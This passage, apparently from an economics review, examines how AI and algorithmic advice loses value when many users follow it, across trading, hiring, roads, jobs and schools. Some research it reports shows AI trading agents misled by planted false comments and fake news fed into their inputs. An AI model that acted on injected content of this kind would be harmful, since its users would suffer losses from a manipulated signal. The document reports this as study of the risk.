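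The formula is more useful as a reminder that half-lives depend on adoption than as a way to predict them. If the AI systems' signals have nothing in common (s = 0), δ is zero and AI has no effect on the half-life. But institutions whose AI systems make unrelated errors would still tend to buy the same underpriced share, because each has found that it is cheap. Dividing by k is also odd, since in the model's own equation for prices, a larger k makes the same orders move the price further, which ought to speed up the decay.

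### AI trading with real money

Live trading tests AI models on outcomes they can't have memorized, because nobody knows them yet. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market where a typical contract pays $1 if an event happens. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, every model lost money. The losses ranged from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaged 22.6%.

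From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, and lost an average of only 1.1%. The comparison is uneven because the Polymarket trial lasted half as long and the models could search the whole site for bets, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 types of market. Models that did more research did no better.

The models' stakes were too small to move prices, so crowding among them did not cause the losses. Even a lone user would have lost money by following their forecasts. To make money, a forecaster has to be more accurate than the market price by enough to cover trading costs, and these models weren't. Newer models may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% in a three-day trial on Polymarket with imaginary money, but three days is far too short to separate skill from luck.

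Hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more in excess returns than those that did not, according to *Generative AI and Asset Management*, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues. Other kinds of fund gained nothing from adopting it. The paper attributes the hedge funds' gains to their AI specialists and to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies. Another version of the paper uses ChatGPT outages as evidence that AI caused the higher returns.

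This 2% to 4% measures V, the gap between users' and non-users' returns, and G may be smaller. If AI adds one percentage point to its users' returns and takes two from those of the funds they trade against, V is three points, but users are only one point better off than if nobody had AI.

The surest profits on prediction markets have come from arbitrage, which means buying a set of contracts for less than it is certain to pay. Suppose "yes" costs 55 cents and "no" costs 40. One of them must pay $1, so buying both for 95 cents guarantees a profit of 5 cents. Buying a contract on every candidate in an election also guarantees a profit if together they cost less than $1. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that traders made about $40 million this way on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. A tip about such an opportunity loses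 its value very quickly, because the first few buyers push the combined price back up to $1.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that about $10.6 million of the $40 million total came from "yes" and "no" contracts on the same outcome, and $29 million from sets of outcomes of which only one could happen. Its own figures are not comparable with the $40 million because it leaves out the first kind and counts the second only when a trader visibly completes the whole set within minutes or converts it through Polymarket's own system. Neither study measures what AI earned. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to find related markets, but their estimate covers all traders, and a simple program can spot that two prices add up to less than $1.

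## Whether many users of AI get the same advice

The returns on some AI trading signals have fallen as more investors adopted AI, but the number of users alone is not enough to predict how fast such returns will fall. Investors reduce each other's gains only if they make the same trade. In the example of the share worth 110 and selling at 100, each follower gains 5 when half of all investors buy it. If an AI's advice instead spreads the same investors evenly over 500 equally underpriced shares, λ is 0.001 for each share and each follower gains 9.99.

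AI advice is correlated when many users tend to get similar recommendations because they use the same or similar models. How much this matters depends on how strong the correlation is.

### Why similarity can matter more than numbers

Suppose that N users each place an order for a share, positive if they buy and negative if they sell. The orders average zero over time, each has a variance of σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. (In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, ρ stood for the correlation between the price and θ. Here it is the correlation between two users' orders.) The variance of the average order is then

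(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N². As N grows, its first term shrinks towards zero but its second stays the same. The table gives the variance as a multiple of σ².

| Users, N | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 |

If a million users typically trade $1,000 each and their orders are unrelated, buying and selling nearly cancel, and the typical net order is $1 million. If the correlation between any two users' orders, ρ, is 0.5, it is $707 million. A thousand funds trading $1 million each also trade $1 billion in total, and if they all get and follow the same recommendation, their net order is the full $1 billion. So a thousand large users acting on the same advice can move a price far more than a million small users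 whose orders are unrelated.

Even a weak correlation between users' orders makes a large crowd's typical net order much larger. With ρ at 0.01, the million users' typical net order is about $100 million, a hundred times what it would be with no correlation. For a very large crowd, the average order varies as much as the average of 1/ρ independent users' orders, which is 100 users when ρ is 0.01 and only two when ρ is 0.5.

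Users' orders can be alike because their AI models have all found the same real bargain or all made the same mistake. A shared discovery moves the price towards its proper value and uses up the gain, while a shared mistake moves the price away from that value. The formula measures crowding when applied to whole orders, and measures how far users push the price from its proper value when applied to the errors alone.

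### How alike different models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between the share's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and correlated the remainder for all 21 pairs of models.

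Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations. Capability scores and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the general test used to measure capability. The variance of the leftover part was 0.021 for a single model and would be 0.010 for the average of an unlimited number of models, so ρ was about 0.5, as in the right-hand column of the table.

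This figure is only an indirect estimate of how alike two users' mistakes are. The leftover part includes reactions to price trends and analysts' views, and some of those reactions may be sensible. Each trade was also the average of five answers from the same model, which hides some of the randomness individual users would see. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of AI trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that an agent can make different decisions even when given identical inputs. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so there is less evidence for the link with capability than the number of pairs suggests.

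Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies. If they really are no more alike, spreading users across AI companies would do little to vary the advice users get. But only about three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Ross and colleagues also give a formula for mixing companies. Suppose that 20% of the variance comes from traits that one company's models share, 30% from information that reaches every model, and 50% from influences on one user alone. The correlation is then 0.5 between users of the same company's models and 0.3 between users of different companies' models. No mix of companies can bring the correlation below 0.3, because the same information reaches every model.

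*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) measured the effect of one shared piece of information on models' ratings of companies. Models read 8,868 analyst reports and rated each company bullish, neutral or bearish. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst's own rating 87.4% of the time when that rating was removed from the report's first sentence, and 94.6% of the time when it was left in. The analysts' ratings predicted later returns poorly, and models that saw them were right only about a third of the time, which is what guessing among three ratings would achieve.

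### A simulated market of AI traders

Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced them, the price followed the true value more closely with all three models tested. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

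Similar behaviour did no harm when the traders had good information. This is not very surprising, because the AI traders in the simulation saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, which the random traders ignored.

In another version, every AI trader read eight comments each round claiming that this estimate was 25–30% too high. The pricing error with only AI traders in the market was five to seven times the error with only random traders. Orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

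These results come from only five runs per setting in the first version and three in the second. The false comments were also unusually forceful, since they were unanimous, appeared in every round, and told the traders to use the lower value. In a real feed, false news would compete with true news. Ren and colleagues describe a test of purpose-made fake news in which 69% of the items reached a trading agent's decision but only 27% changed the trade.

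### AI agents that herded less than people

Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, found what looks like the opposite in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated an experiment on herding, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow the market. The original participants were 32 financial professionals. In the basic version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

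On average, four language models from 2024 and 2025 traded on their own signal in 61% of decisions in one version and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The professionals followed the crowd against their own signal about 5% or 6% of the time, and the models never did.

This cost the AI agents money. In the version where they nearly always followed their own signal, the price reacted too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd was sometimes the best choice. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Even a trader with a bad private signal should have valued the asset at 83 and bought it. One model ignored the earlier trades, valued it at 30 and chose to sell. In a 2026 version of the study, Hansen and Lee gave the agents guidance on making the most profitable decision. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average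 expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A fund would presumably give its AI similar guidance, so the low rate of herding may not hold in practice.

The experiment also leaves out the main cause of correlated advice, because it gives each agent a separate signal. Two signals that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, have a correlation of only 0.16. If two agents see the same signal and both always trade on it, their trades have a correlation of 1. Hansen and Lee say they did not set out to test what happens when many traders use the same model, so their finding is compatible with that of Ross and colleagues. If an AI relies on its own information, users' trades will vary when they give it different information and be alike when they all give it the same news.

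### How much users themselves vary the advice

People describe different circumstances and ask in their own words, which should make the advice they get less alike. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers for life.

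The wording of the requests did matter. Simulated people had about 5% more wealth at age 60 when the requests came from men rather than women, or from people who knew more about finance. GPT-5.2 recommended holding more in diversified share funds to men than to women. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when only the stated gender differed between otherwise identical requests.

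Everyone still got much the same broad advice. Nearly all the simulated people ended up owning diversified share funds and held a smaller proportion of their savings in shares as they aged past 45. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

Different requests lower ρ only if they differ for unrelated reasons. GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer shares when a request mentioned uncertainty about the economy. That advice is reasonable for one worried person, but in a crisis millions of people might mention the same worry in the same week and all get the same advice.

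Models may also make little use of the details people provide. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios from 20 investment products for 1,000 invented clients. The client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57–88% of the weight in predicting most models' recommendations, while income hardly mattered. Any two clients had roughly 41–55% of their money in the same products, depending on the model. This overlap rose to about 60% for the three newer models when they had to search the web first, probably because searching led them to the same current products.

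AI advice can bring people with opposite leanings closer together, even though sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user, may make the advice vary from person to person. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing and giving money away. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either talked to an AI or did not. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

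An AI told to be even more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no AI. The most likely reason is that people learned something from the conversation, since they also did better on questions with a right answer. The effect on crowding depends on the decision. People don't get in each other's way by saving similar amounts, but they do if they all buy the same small company's shares.

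### When a better shared algorithm makes its users worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can leave firms worse off, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces.

Suppose two firms each want to hire someone from the same three applicants, of whom one is excellent, one good and one poor. An algorithm correctly ranks the excellent applicant first but puts the poor one second. If both firms use it, one hires the excellent applicant and the other hires the poor one. The second firm's own interviewers might well have noticed that the good applicant was better.

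In this numerical example, the three applicants are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, and chance decides which firm hires first. Each firm's interviewers rank the best applicant first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each additional pair of applicants in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number, here 2 for the interviewers and 2.15 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

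| | Rival uses its interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its interviewers | 62.07 | 61.52 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.60 | 61.65 |

Each firm does better following the algorithm, whatever its rival does. The gain from following, V, is 1.53 if the rival doesn't follow and 0.13 if it does. But when both follow, each gets 61.65, compared with 62.07 when neither does, so the users' net gain, G, is −0.42.

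In this example, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, and the loss is under 1%. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain from sharing it. If it is slightly less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own interviewers.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small, about 4% in one and 0.2% in another with three firms. They found ranking models in which sharing makes no difference, and one case with 15 applicants where a firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. But when bad hires can cost a firm more than they bring in, they constructed cases where sharing turns a positive total into a negative one.

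*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) shows that if each firm chooses the advice that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, provided that no hire has a negative value and each source of advice is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one.

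The proof compares the firms' actual hires with those in the best arrangement. Some applicants from the best arrangement are unavailable when their firm's turn comes because other firms have already hired them. If these applicants account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the actual hires are worth at least half as well. If they account for less, the firms whose applicants are still available would do well by switching advice. Since no firm wants to switch, these firms must already be doing at least as well. The loss can therefore still be serious, but it can't exceed half the value of the best arrangement.

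*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) adds that separate judgements are often alike too, because interviewers share prejudices and companies train algorithms on overlapping data. In the paper's simulations, separate judgements led to better hires than one ordinary shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate judgements led to the best hires. A shared tool is therefore weak mainly when it replaces many sources of information with one. However, collecting the judgements could be expensive, and firms might not want to give theirs to a tool that rivals use.

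In these models, firms hire one after another. If they all approach the top-ranked applicant at once, as in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026), at most one succeeds, which is a problem of limited places.

### Who gains when followers err together

In financial markets, investors can profit from an error that others share. When half of investors follow the false tip about a share worth 100, an owner who ignores the tip can sell to them at 105 and gain the 5 that each buyer loses. If AI users' errors were unrelated, their orders would mostly cancel out, the price would stay near 100 and the owner would gain almost nothing.

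Someone who knows the true value and trades in proportion to the pricing error makes an average profit proportional to the variance of that error. With very many AI users, this variance is proportional to ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between users' errors and σ² is the variance of each user's error. The profit is therefore close to zero when the users' errors are unrelated, and at a correlation of 0.5 it is half of what it would be if all users made the same error.

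In *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, Alsahli (2026) argues to professional fund managers that private investors who rely on similar chatbots will be wrong together, so careful stock picking could pay again. If the Grossman–Stiglitz argument holds, such profits would attract more research, which would limit them. Fund managers would also have to know when the AI users are wrong. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, betting against the AI traders would have made money when those traders believed the false comments and lost money when they had good information.

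In the hiring example, a firm doesn't gain just by being independent either. If it keeps its ordinary interviewers while its rival uses the algorithm, it gets 61.52, slightly less than the 61.65 it would get by using the algorithm too. But if its interviewers were as accurate as the algorithm and made different mistakes, it would get 63.05. Hedden and Raghavan expect firms to look for such an advantage by collecting information that the shared tool lacks and hiring good people it overlooks. In this example, the rival still using the algorithm would also get 63.05, because its competitor would less often have already hired its first choice.

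## Advice about limited places: roads, jobs and schools

Two firms that follow the same ranking can't both hire the best applicant, so the advice loses value even though no price changes. The same happens wherever places are limited, such as space on a road, vacancies in a town or seats in a school. In the share example, trading only moved a fixed gain from one person to another. A detour or a filled vacancy can make people better off in total, but that gain can disappear if too many people follow the same advice.

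### A blocked road and a detour

Suppose 1,000 drivers are heading for a blocked road that takes 40 minutes however many stay on it. An app recommends a detour that takes 15 + x/40 minutes when x drivers use it.

| Drivers on the detour | Detour takes (minutes) | Each one saves | All together save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 2,250 |
| 300 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 5,250 |
| 500 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 6,250 |
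| 700 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 5,250 |
| 900 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 2,250 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If λ is the share of drivers who take the detour, the gain from following the advice is V(λ) = 25(1 − λ) minutes. Drivers who don't take it still need 40 minutes, so the users' net gain, G, equals V. The total gain, W, averages 25λ(1 − λ) minutes per driver, which is highest when half of all drivers take the detour.

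If drivers consider only their own travel time, more than 500 will take the detour. When 900 are on it, one more driver saves about 2.5 minutes by joining them, but delays each of the 900 by 1.5 seconds, or 22.5 minutes in total. A toll worth 12.5 minutes of a driver's time would keep the number at 500. But the drivers would be no better off than on the blocked road, because the whole gain would go to whoever collected the toll.

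Suppose 100 local residents also have to use the detour, and the 15 minutes already allows for them. If all 1,000 drivers are sent that way, each resident loses 25 minutes. When the residents' delay is counted, the best number of drivers to send falls from 500 to 450. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed most of its side streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending drivers through them to the George Washington Bridge.

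Traffic researchers anticipated these problems long before smartphones. In *Dynamic Network Models and Driver Information Systems* (1991), Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi warned of overreaction, where so many drivers respond to a report of congestion that the jam moves to another road, and of concentration, where information makes drivers' choices more alike. Without that information, drivers spread out partly because they disagree about which road is fastest. In the same year, Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan simulated commuters on parallel highways and varied the share who had live information. The benefit depended on how readily drivers switched roads, and when many switched for any small saving, information could make traffic worse.

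*Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps* (Arora and colleagues at Google, 2021) estimated that Google Maps users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time, and that those the app sent on a different route from usual saved 12.5%. These figures come from a simulation based on traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual, and they don't show how the saving changes as more drivers use the app.

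### Job-search help that costs other people jobs

A job seeker who gets help may take a vacancy that somebody else would have filled. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested for this in France in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered intensive help at none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all, then chose the individuals at random. Those eligible were under 30, had a college diploma and had typically been out of work for more than six months. Private firms helped them find vacancies and prepare for interviews, with one adviser for every 30 people instead of the usual 120.

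In preliminary results from March 2012, Crepon and colleagues found that unemployed men offered help were 5.1 percentage points more likely to have a durable job contract six months later than other eligible men in the same area. But the eligible men in those areas who were not offered help were 3.9 points less likely to have one than men in areas where nobody got help. So V was 5.1 points, while G was only 1.2 points and not reliably different from zero. A study that compared men only within the same area would have made the programme look about four times as effective as it was.

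This is displacement, in which people who follow advice gain by making things worse for those who don't. It was worst where men competed mainly with other educated job seekers. There, the men without help did 10.6 points worse than similar men in areas where nobody was helped, and even the men with help did slightly worse. The researchers were surprised to find no sign of displacement among women. In a later working paper, Crépon and colleagues reported that the gains to those helped were temporary and concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

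### Job-search advice that crowds its own followers

Online advice costs far less than a personal adviser, so an employment service can easily give it to everyone. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment insurance benefits in Denmark on 17 March 2019. They had to log in to the official job site every week. One group saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had listed. Another saw up to three other occupations that unemployed people from the same line of work had often moved into. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

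The share of people who got advice was zero in 10 municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44. Since people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, Altmann and colleagues measured this share, λ, across each person's own municipality and those bordering it, and found that it ranged from 10% to 91%.

Where λ was below a half, people who saw either kind of advice worked about 9.5% more hours over the next year than the control group and earned about 8.5% more. Where λ was between a half and three-quarters, only the vacancy numbers helped, raising earnings by 2.1%. Above three-quarters, no form of advice helped. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a summary by the same researchers for IZA World of Labor, puts the gain in hours at low λ more cautiously, at "more than 5%".

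In Denmark, unlike in France, people without advice did not lose out, and they may even have earned slightly more where many others had it. Job applications suggest why. When few people got advice, it led them to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy. When many did, they competed with one another in those occupations, which left less competition where people without advice were applying. The French programme, by contrast, helped people compete for much the same jobs as before.

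Altmann and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the effects. For the occupational recommendations, V is 18,412 − 26,198λ Danish kroner a year, and people without advice gain 7,915λ. The table gives all three measures, calculated from these lines, as percentages of the sample's average earnings of 146,214 kroner. W is the average over all job seekers.

| Share advised, λ | V | G | W |
|---|---|---|---|
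| 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0 |
| ¼ | 8.1 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| ½ | 3.6 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| ¾ | −0.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

W has almost the same shape as in the detour example. It is near zero at either end and peaks when about half of people are advised. The match is partly luck, because the gain to people without advice is uncertain, and if it is zero, the best share to advise falls to about 35%. The last row also uses a λ higher than any in the experiment.

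The size of the gains is a little hard to explain, because the share of applications going to recommended occupations rose only from 26.5% to about 27.1%. However, the site recorded only the applications that people registered to meet the benefit rules, so it may have missed other changes.

AI could greatly increase the number of people who search in this way. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open whether AI agents that search on people's behalf would cause enough congestion to cancel out the benefit of easier searching.

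### School recommendations that undo their own forecasts

New York City has more than 900 high school programmes. Applicants rank the ones they want, and a central algorithm matches each applicant to one programme. The city also estimates each applicant's chances, and "High" means admission is at least 99% likely. But if the city used these estimates to recommend programmes, the extra applications could make the estimates wrong.

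In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated this with applications from 2024–25. They recommended 56 programmes at high-performing schools to students from middle schools that rarely send anyone to such schools. Each student's recommendations included every programme within 45 minutes of home where they had a High chance of getting in. When a fifth of the students put a recommended programme at the top of their list, only 70% of those who applied to one got a place.

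Students with the fewest options suffered most. Among those with only one suitable programme nearby, 51.6% got in, compared with 91.3% of those with five or more. A cruder method that gave every student at a middle school the same list did even worse, with most programmes rejecting over half of their applicants.

Evidence from Chile is mixed. *A Decade of Centralized School Choice in Chile* reports that personalised recommendations and warnings about risky applications help families but create congestion. However, *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions* (Allende, Neilson and Ochoa, 2025), a work in progress, found that giving guidance across whole local markets left fewer children without a school and caused no harmful congestion.

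One possible explanation is that the advice had different aims. Many Chilean families list too few schools and end up with no place. Advice to add more schools can fill seats that would otherwise stay empty, so a child can gain a place without taking one from another child. This may also be why personalised information worked well for college applicants. *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised the chance of a place by 44% for applicants who had previously had no place.

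Advice about which schools are best is more likely to be limited by the number of places. In an experiment by Allende, Gallego and Neilson (2019), families who got a video and a personalised report card chose better schools, and their children later scored 0.2 standard deviations higher in tests. In the researchers' model of a nationwide programme, limited capacity reduces this gain. But schools also have more reason to improve when families pay attention to quality, so the number of good places can grow, whereas the capacity of a detour stays fixed unless someone widens the road.

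### Recommending different places to different people

Chiang and colleagues deal with congestion by limiting how many students receive each recommendation. They start with the previous year's applications and simulate some students adding a recommended programme to the top of their lists. If a programme then rejects too many applicants with High chances, they lower its limit and rerun the simulation, repeating this until every programme passes.

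A second step allocates the limited recommendations among students. It maximizes the sum of the square roots of the number of recommendations each student receives. A student's first recommendation counts as 1 and the second adds only 0.41, so the method gives as many students as possible one recommendation before it gives anyone two. The table shows the results when a fifth of students follow the advice.

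| Method | Recommendations | Students advised | Accepted, of those who applied | Placed in a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Limits only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Limits, spread across students | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last method places 9% more students than unlimited advice does and makes almost 40% fewer recommendations. Among students with only one suitable programme nearby, the acceptance rate rises from 51.6% to 76.2%.

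The city tried the method by email in the autumn of 2025, with 15 programmes. Of the 444 applicants who got recommendations, 16.4% listed a recommended programme. In a control group of 822, 10.5% listed a programme they would have been recommended. Such programmes admitted 5.6% of the advised group and 3.3% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the 25 advised students who were actually in the running for a recommended programme was rejected. That is reassuring, but 444 people spread over 15 programmes were unlikely to crowd one another, so the trial is better evidence of whether families follow such advice than of whether the limits work at scale.

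Limits also go out of date. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated them with the following year's applications, the limits for 4 of the 15 programmes dropped to zero because those programmes had become too popular to recommend safely.

Even a perfect limit doesn't make W positive. The method protects applicants with High chances, but an advised student can still take a seat from someone whose chances were lower. More than half of the recommended programmes had more applicants than seats the year before, and for those the advice mostly changed who got in. This was partly the aim, since the city wanted to reduce disparities in access.

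Another way to spread people out is optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving things from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. For job advice, it matches people to vacancies so that the total fit is as good as possible while each vacancy gets only its share of people.

Suppose job A is worth 9 to Ann and 8 to Ben, and job B is worth 8 to Ann and 4 to Ben. An ordinary recommender sends both to job A. If they have equal chances and the loser gets nothing, the advice is worth 4.5 to Ann and 4 to Ben. Sending Ann to B and Ben to A gives each of them 8, for a total of 16. The opposite pairing totals 13, so the method sends Ann to B and Ben to A.

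*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) trains a job recommender to spread people across jobs. The system learns to predict which jobs people apply for, and training adds a penalty when its recommendations are hard to spread evenly. A larger penalty spreads people out more but can worsen the fit between people and jobs. On data from the Flemish employment service and the American site CareerBuilder, some settings spread the recommendations more evenly with almost no loss of accuracy. The test measured accuracy by how well the system predicted people's past applications, so it can't show whether more people would find work.

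Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts, has tested a similar idea on real users. Its workers save jobs they like and get a notification when a firm posts a shift. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) found that recommending the jobs workers were most likely to save led many workers to popular jobs with few openings. In simulations of that approach, 57.6% of job seekers found work in each round. Fixed limits on how often the system could recommend each job raised this to 64.2%, and limits that adjusted to unfilled shifts raised it to 70.0%.

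Timee then used the adjustable limits in Aomori prefecture for a month in early 2026, with neighbouring Iwate for comparison. The number of matches rose, but something else in Aomori could have contributed to the rise, since the trial compared only two prefectures.

### What spreading people out costs them, and why they may ignore it

In the job example, following the advice lowers Ann's fit from 9 to 8. She has no reason to ignore it if she knows that Ben is applying for job A, because competing with him is worth only 4.5 to her. But if job B were worth 3 to each of them, whoever the system sent there would do better to take an even chance at job A. Advice that spreads people out is therefore stable only when the second choice is worth at least as much as a fair chance at the first.

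The detour fails this test. If an app tells 500 randomly chosen drivers to stay on the blocked road, any one of them can save about 12.5 minutes by taking the detour instead. The app could swap the two groups every day, so that each driver saves 6.25 minutes a day on average. But a driver who took the detour every day would save 12.5, as long as few others did the same. A company whose app competes for users also has a reason to send its own users on the detour and leave other drivers on the blocked road.

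On Timee, the new system may even have improved the fit between workers and jobs. Workers were more likely to save the jobs it showed them, apparently because they saw the same popular jobs less often. This is probably a special case, since shifts are often similar.

For ordinary jobs, a recommender can give worse advice if it considers only a person's chances of being hired. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with the French public employment service. Job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone.

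In the model behind these experiments, people apply only if a job is attractive enough to justify the effort and the risk of rejection. The minimum attractiveness is a constant plus (effort of applying + pain of rejection)/p, where p is the chance of being hired. If crowding halves p, the second term doubles. Some people will then stop applying, which relieves some of the congestion, but they get nothing from the advice.

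Many families in New York ignored the recommendations, and the reason they gave most often was that the programme's subject didn't match the student's interests. The system considered travel time, school performance and the chance of admission, but not whether the student wanted to study art or engineering. Including these interests would make the advice more useful and, as long as they differed between students, reduce congestion.

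Others may not have noticed the advice. Only 19.8% of the advised students clicked on a link in the emails. *The Promise and Limits of Digital Nudges* reports that in a trial of school recommendations in Recife, Brazil, 14–24% of families actively engaged with the recommendations and the overall effect was small.

Low take-up makes congestion less likely but makes it hard to set the right limit on recommendations. Suppose a programme has room for 20 more students. If 10% of families follow the advice, the city can recommend the programme to 200 students, but if 40% do, those recommendations bring 80 applicants and 60 rejections. For its trial, New York set its limits as if 40% would follow, although only 16.4% of the advised students listed a recommended programme. These limits protected families from false promises, but some students who could have had a place never got the recommendation.

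## Advice that helps firms, farmers and applicants outdo rivals

Unlike a school with a fixed number of seats, a market lets sellers offer as much as they want, but when one seller offers more, the price falls for all of them. Each firm may therefore gain by following advice to expand, whatever its rivals do, but if they all expand, they may all end up poorer while their customers pay less.

### Two firms and their buyers

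Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each starts by making 25 units, so the price is 50 and each earns 25 × 50 = 1,250.

One firm then asks an adviser how much to make. If it makes q units while its rival makes 25, its profit is q(75 − q), which is highest when q is 37.5. The price falls to 37.5, so the firm earns 1,406 and its rival, still making 25, earns only 938.

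The rival takes the same advice. Its best reply to the first firm's output of 37.5 is 31.25, the first firm's best reply to that is 34.4, and the changes get smaller until both firms make 33.3. At that point neither firm can gain by changing only its own output, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The table includes the buyers' surplus, which is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

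| | Neither follows | One follows | Both follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| Follower's profit | – | 1,406 | 1,111 |
| Non-follower's profit | 1,250 | 938 | – |
| Buyers' surplus | 1,250 | 1,953 | 2,222 |
| Everyone together | 3,750 | 4,297 | 4,444 |

The gain from following, V, is 156 for a firm whose rival doesn't follow. When both follow, V is still 69, because a firm that went back to 25 units while its rival stayed at 33.3 would earn 1,042, which is 69 less. But the users' net gain, G, is −139 for each firm, so the two firms lose 278 between them. Buyers gain 972, which makes the total gain, W, 694.

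G is negative partly because of where the firms started. Together they made 50 units, exactly what a monopolist would make, so any change had to lower their joint profit. If each had started at 40 units, earning 800, the same adviser would have told them to cut back. Each would then have earned 1,111, and the buyers' surplus would have fallen from 3,200 to 2,222. Good advice to sellers can therefore help or hurt their customers, depending on whether each seller was making too little or too much to maximize its own profit.

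### A laboratory test with three sellers

*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment from February 2025 in which people without advice produced too much. It placed 129 British participants in 43 groups of three, and each participant chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price was again 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. At the equilibrium, each person makes 24.75 units and earns 613. The three would earn the most together at 16.5 units each, and nothing at 33 each.

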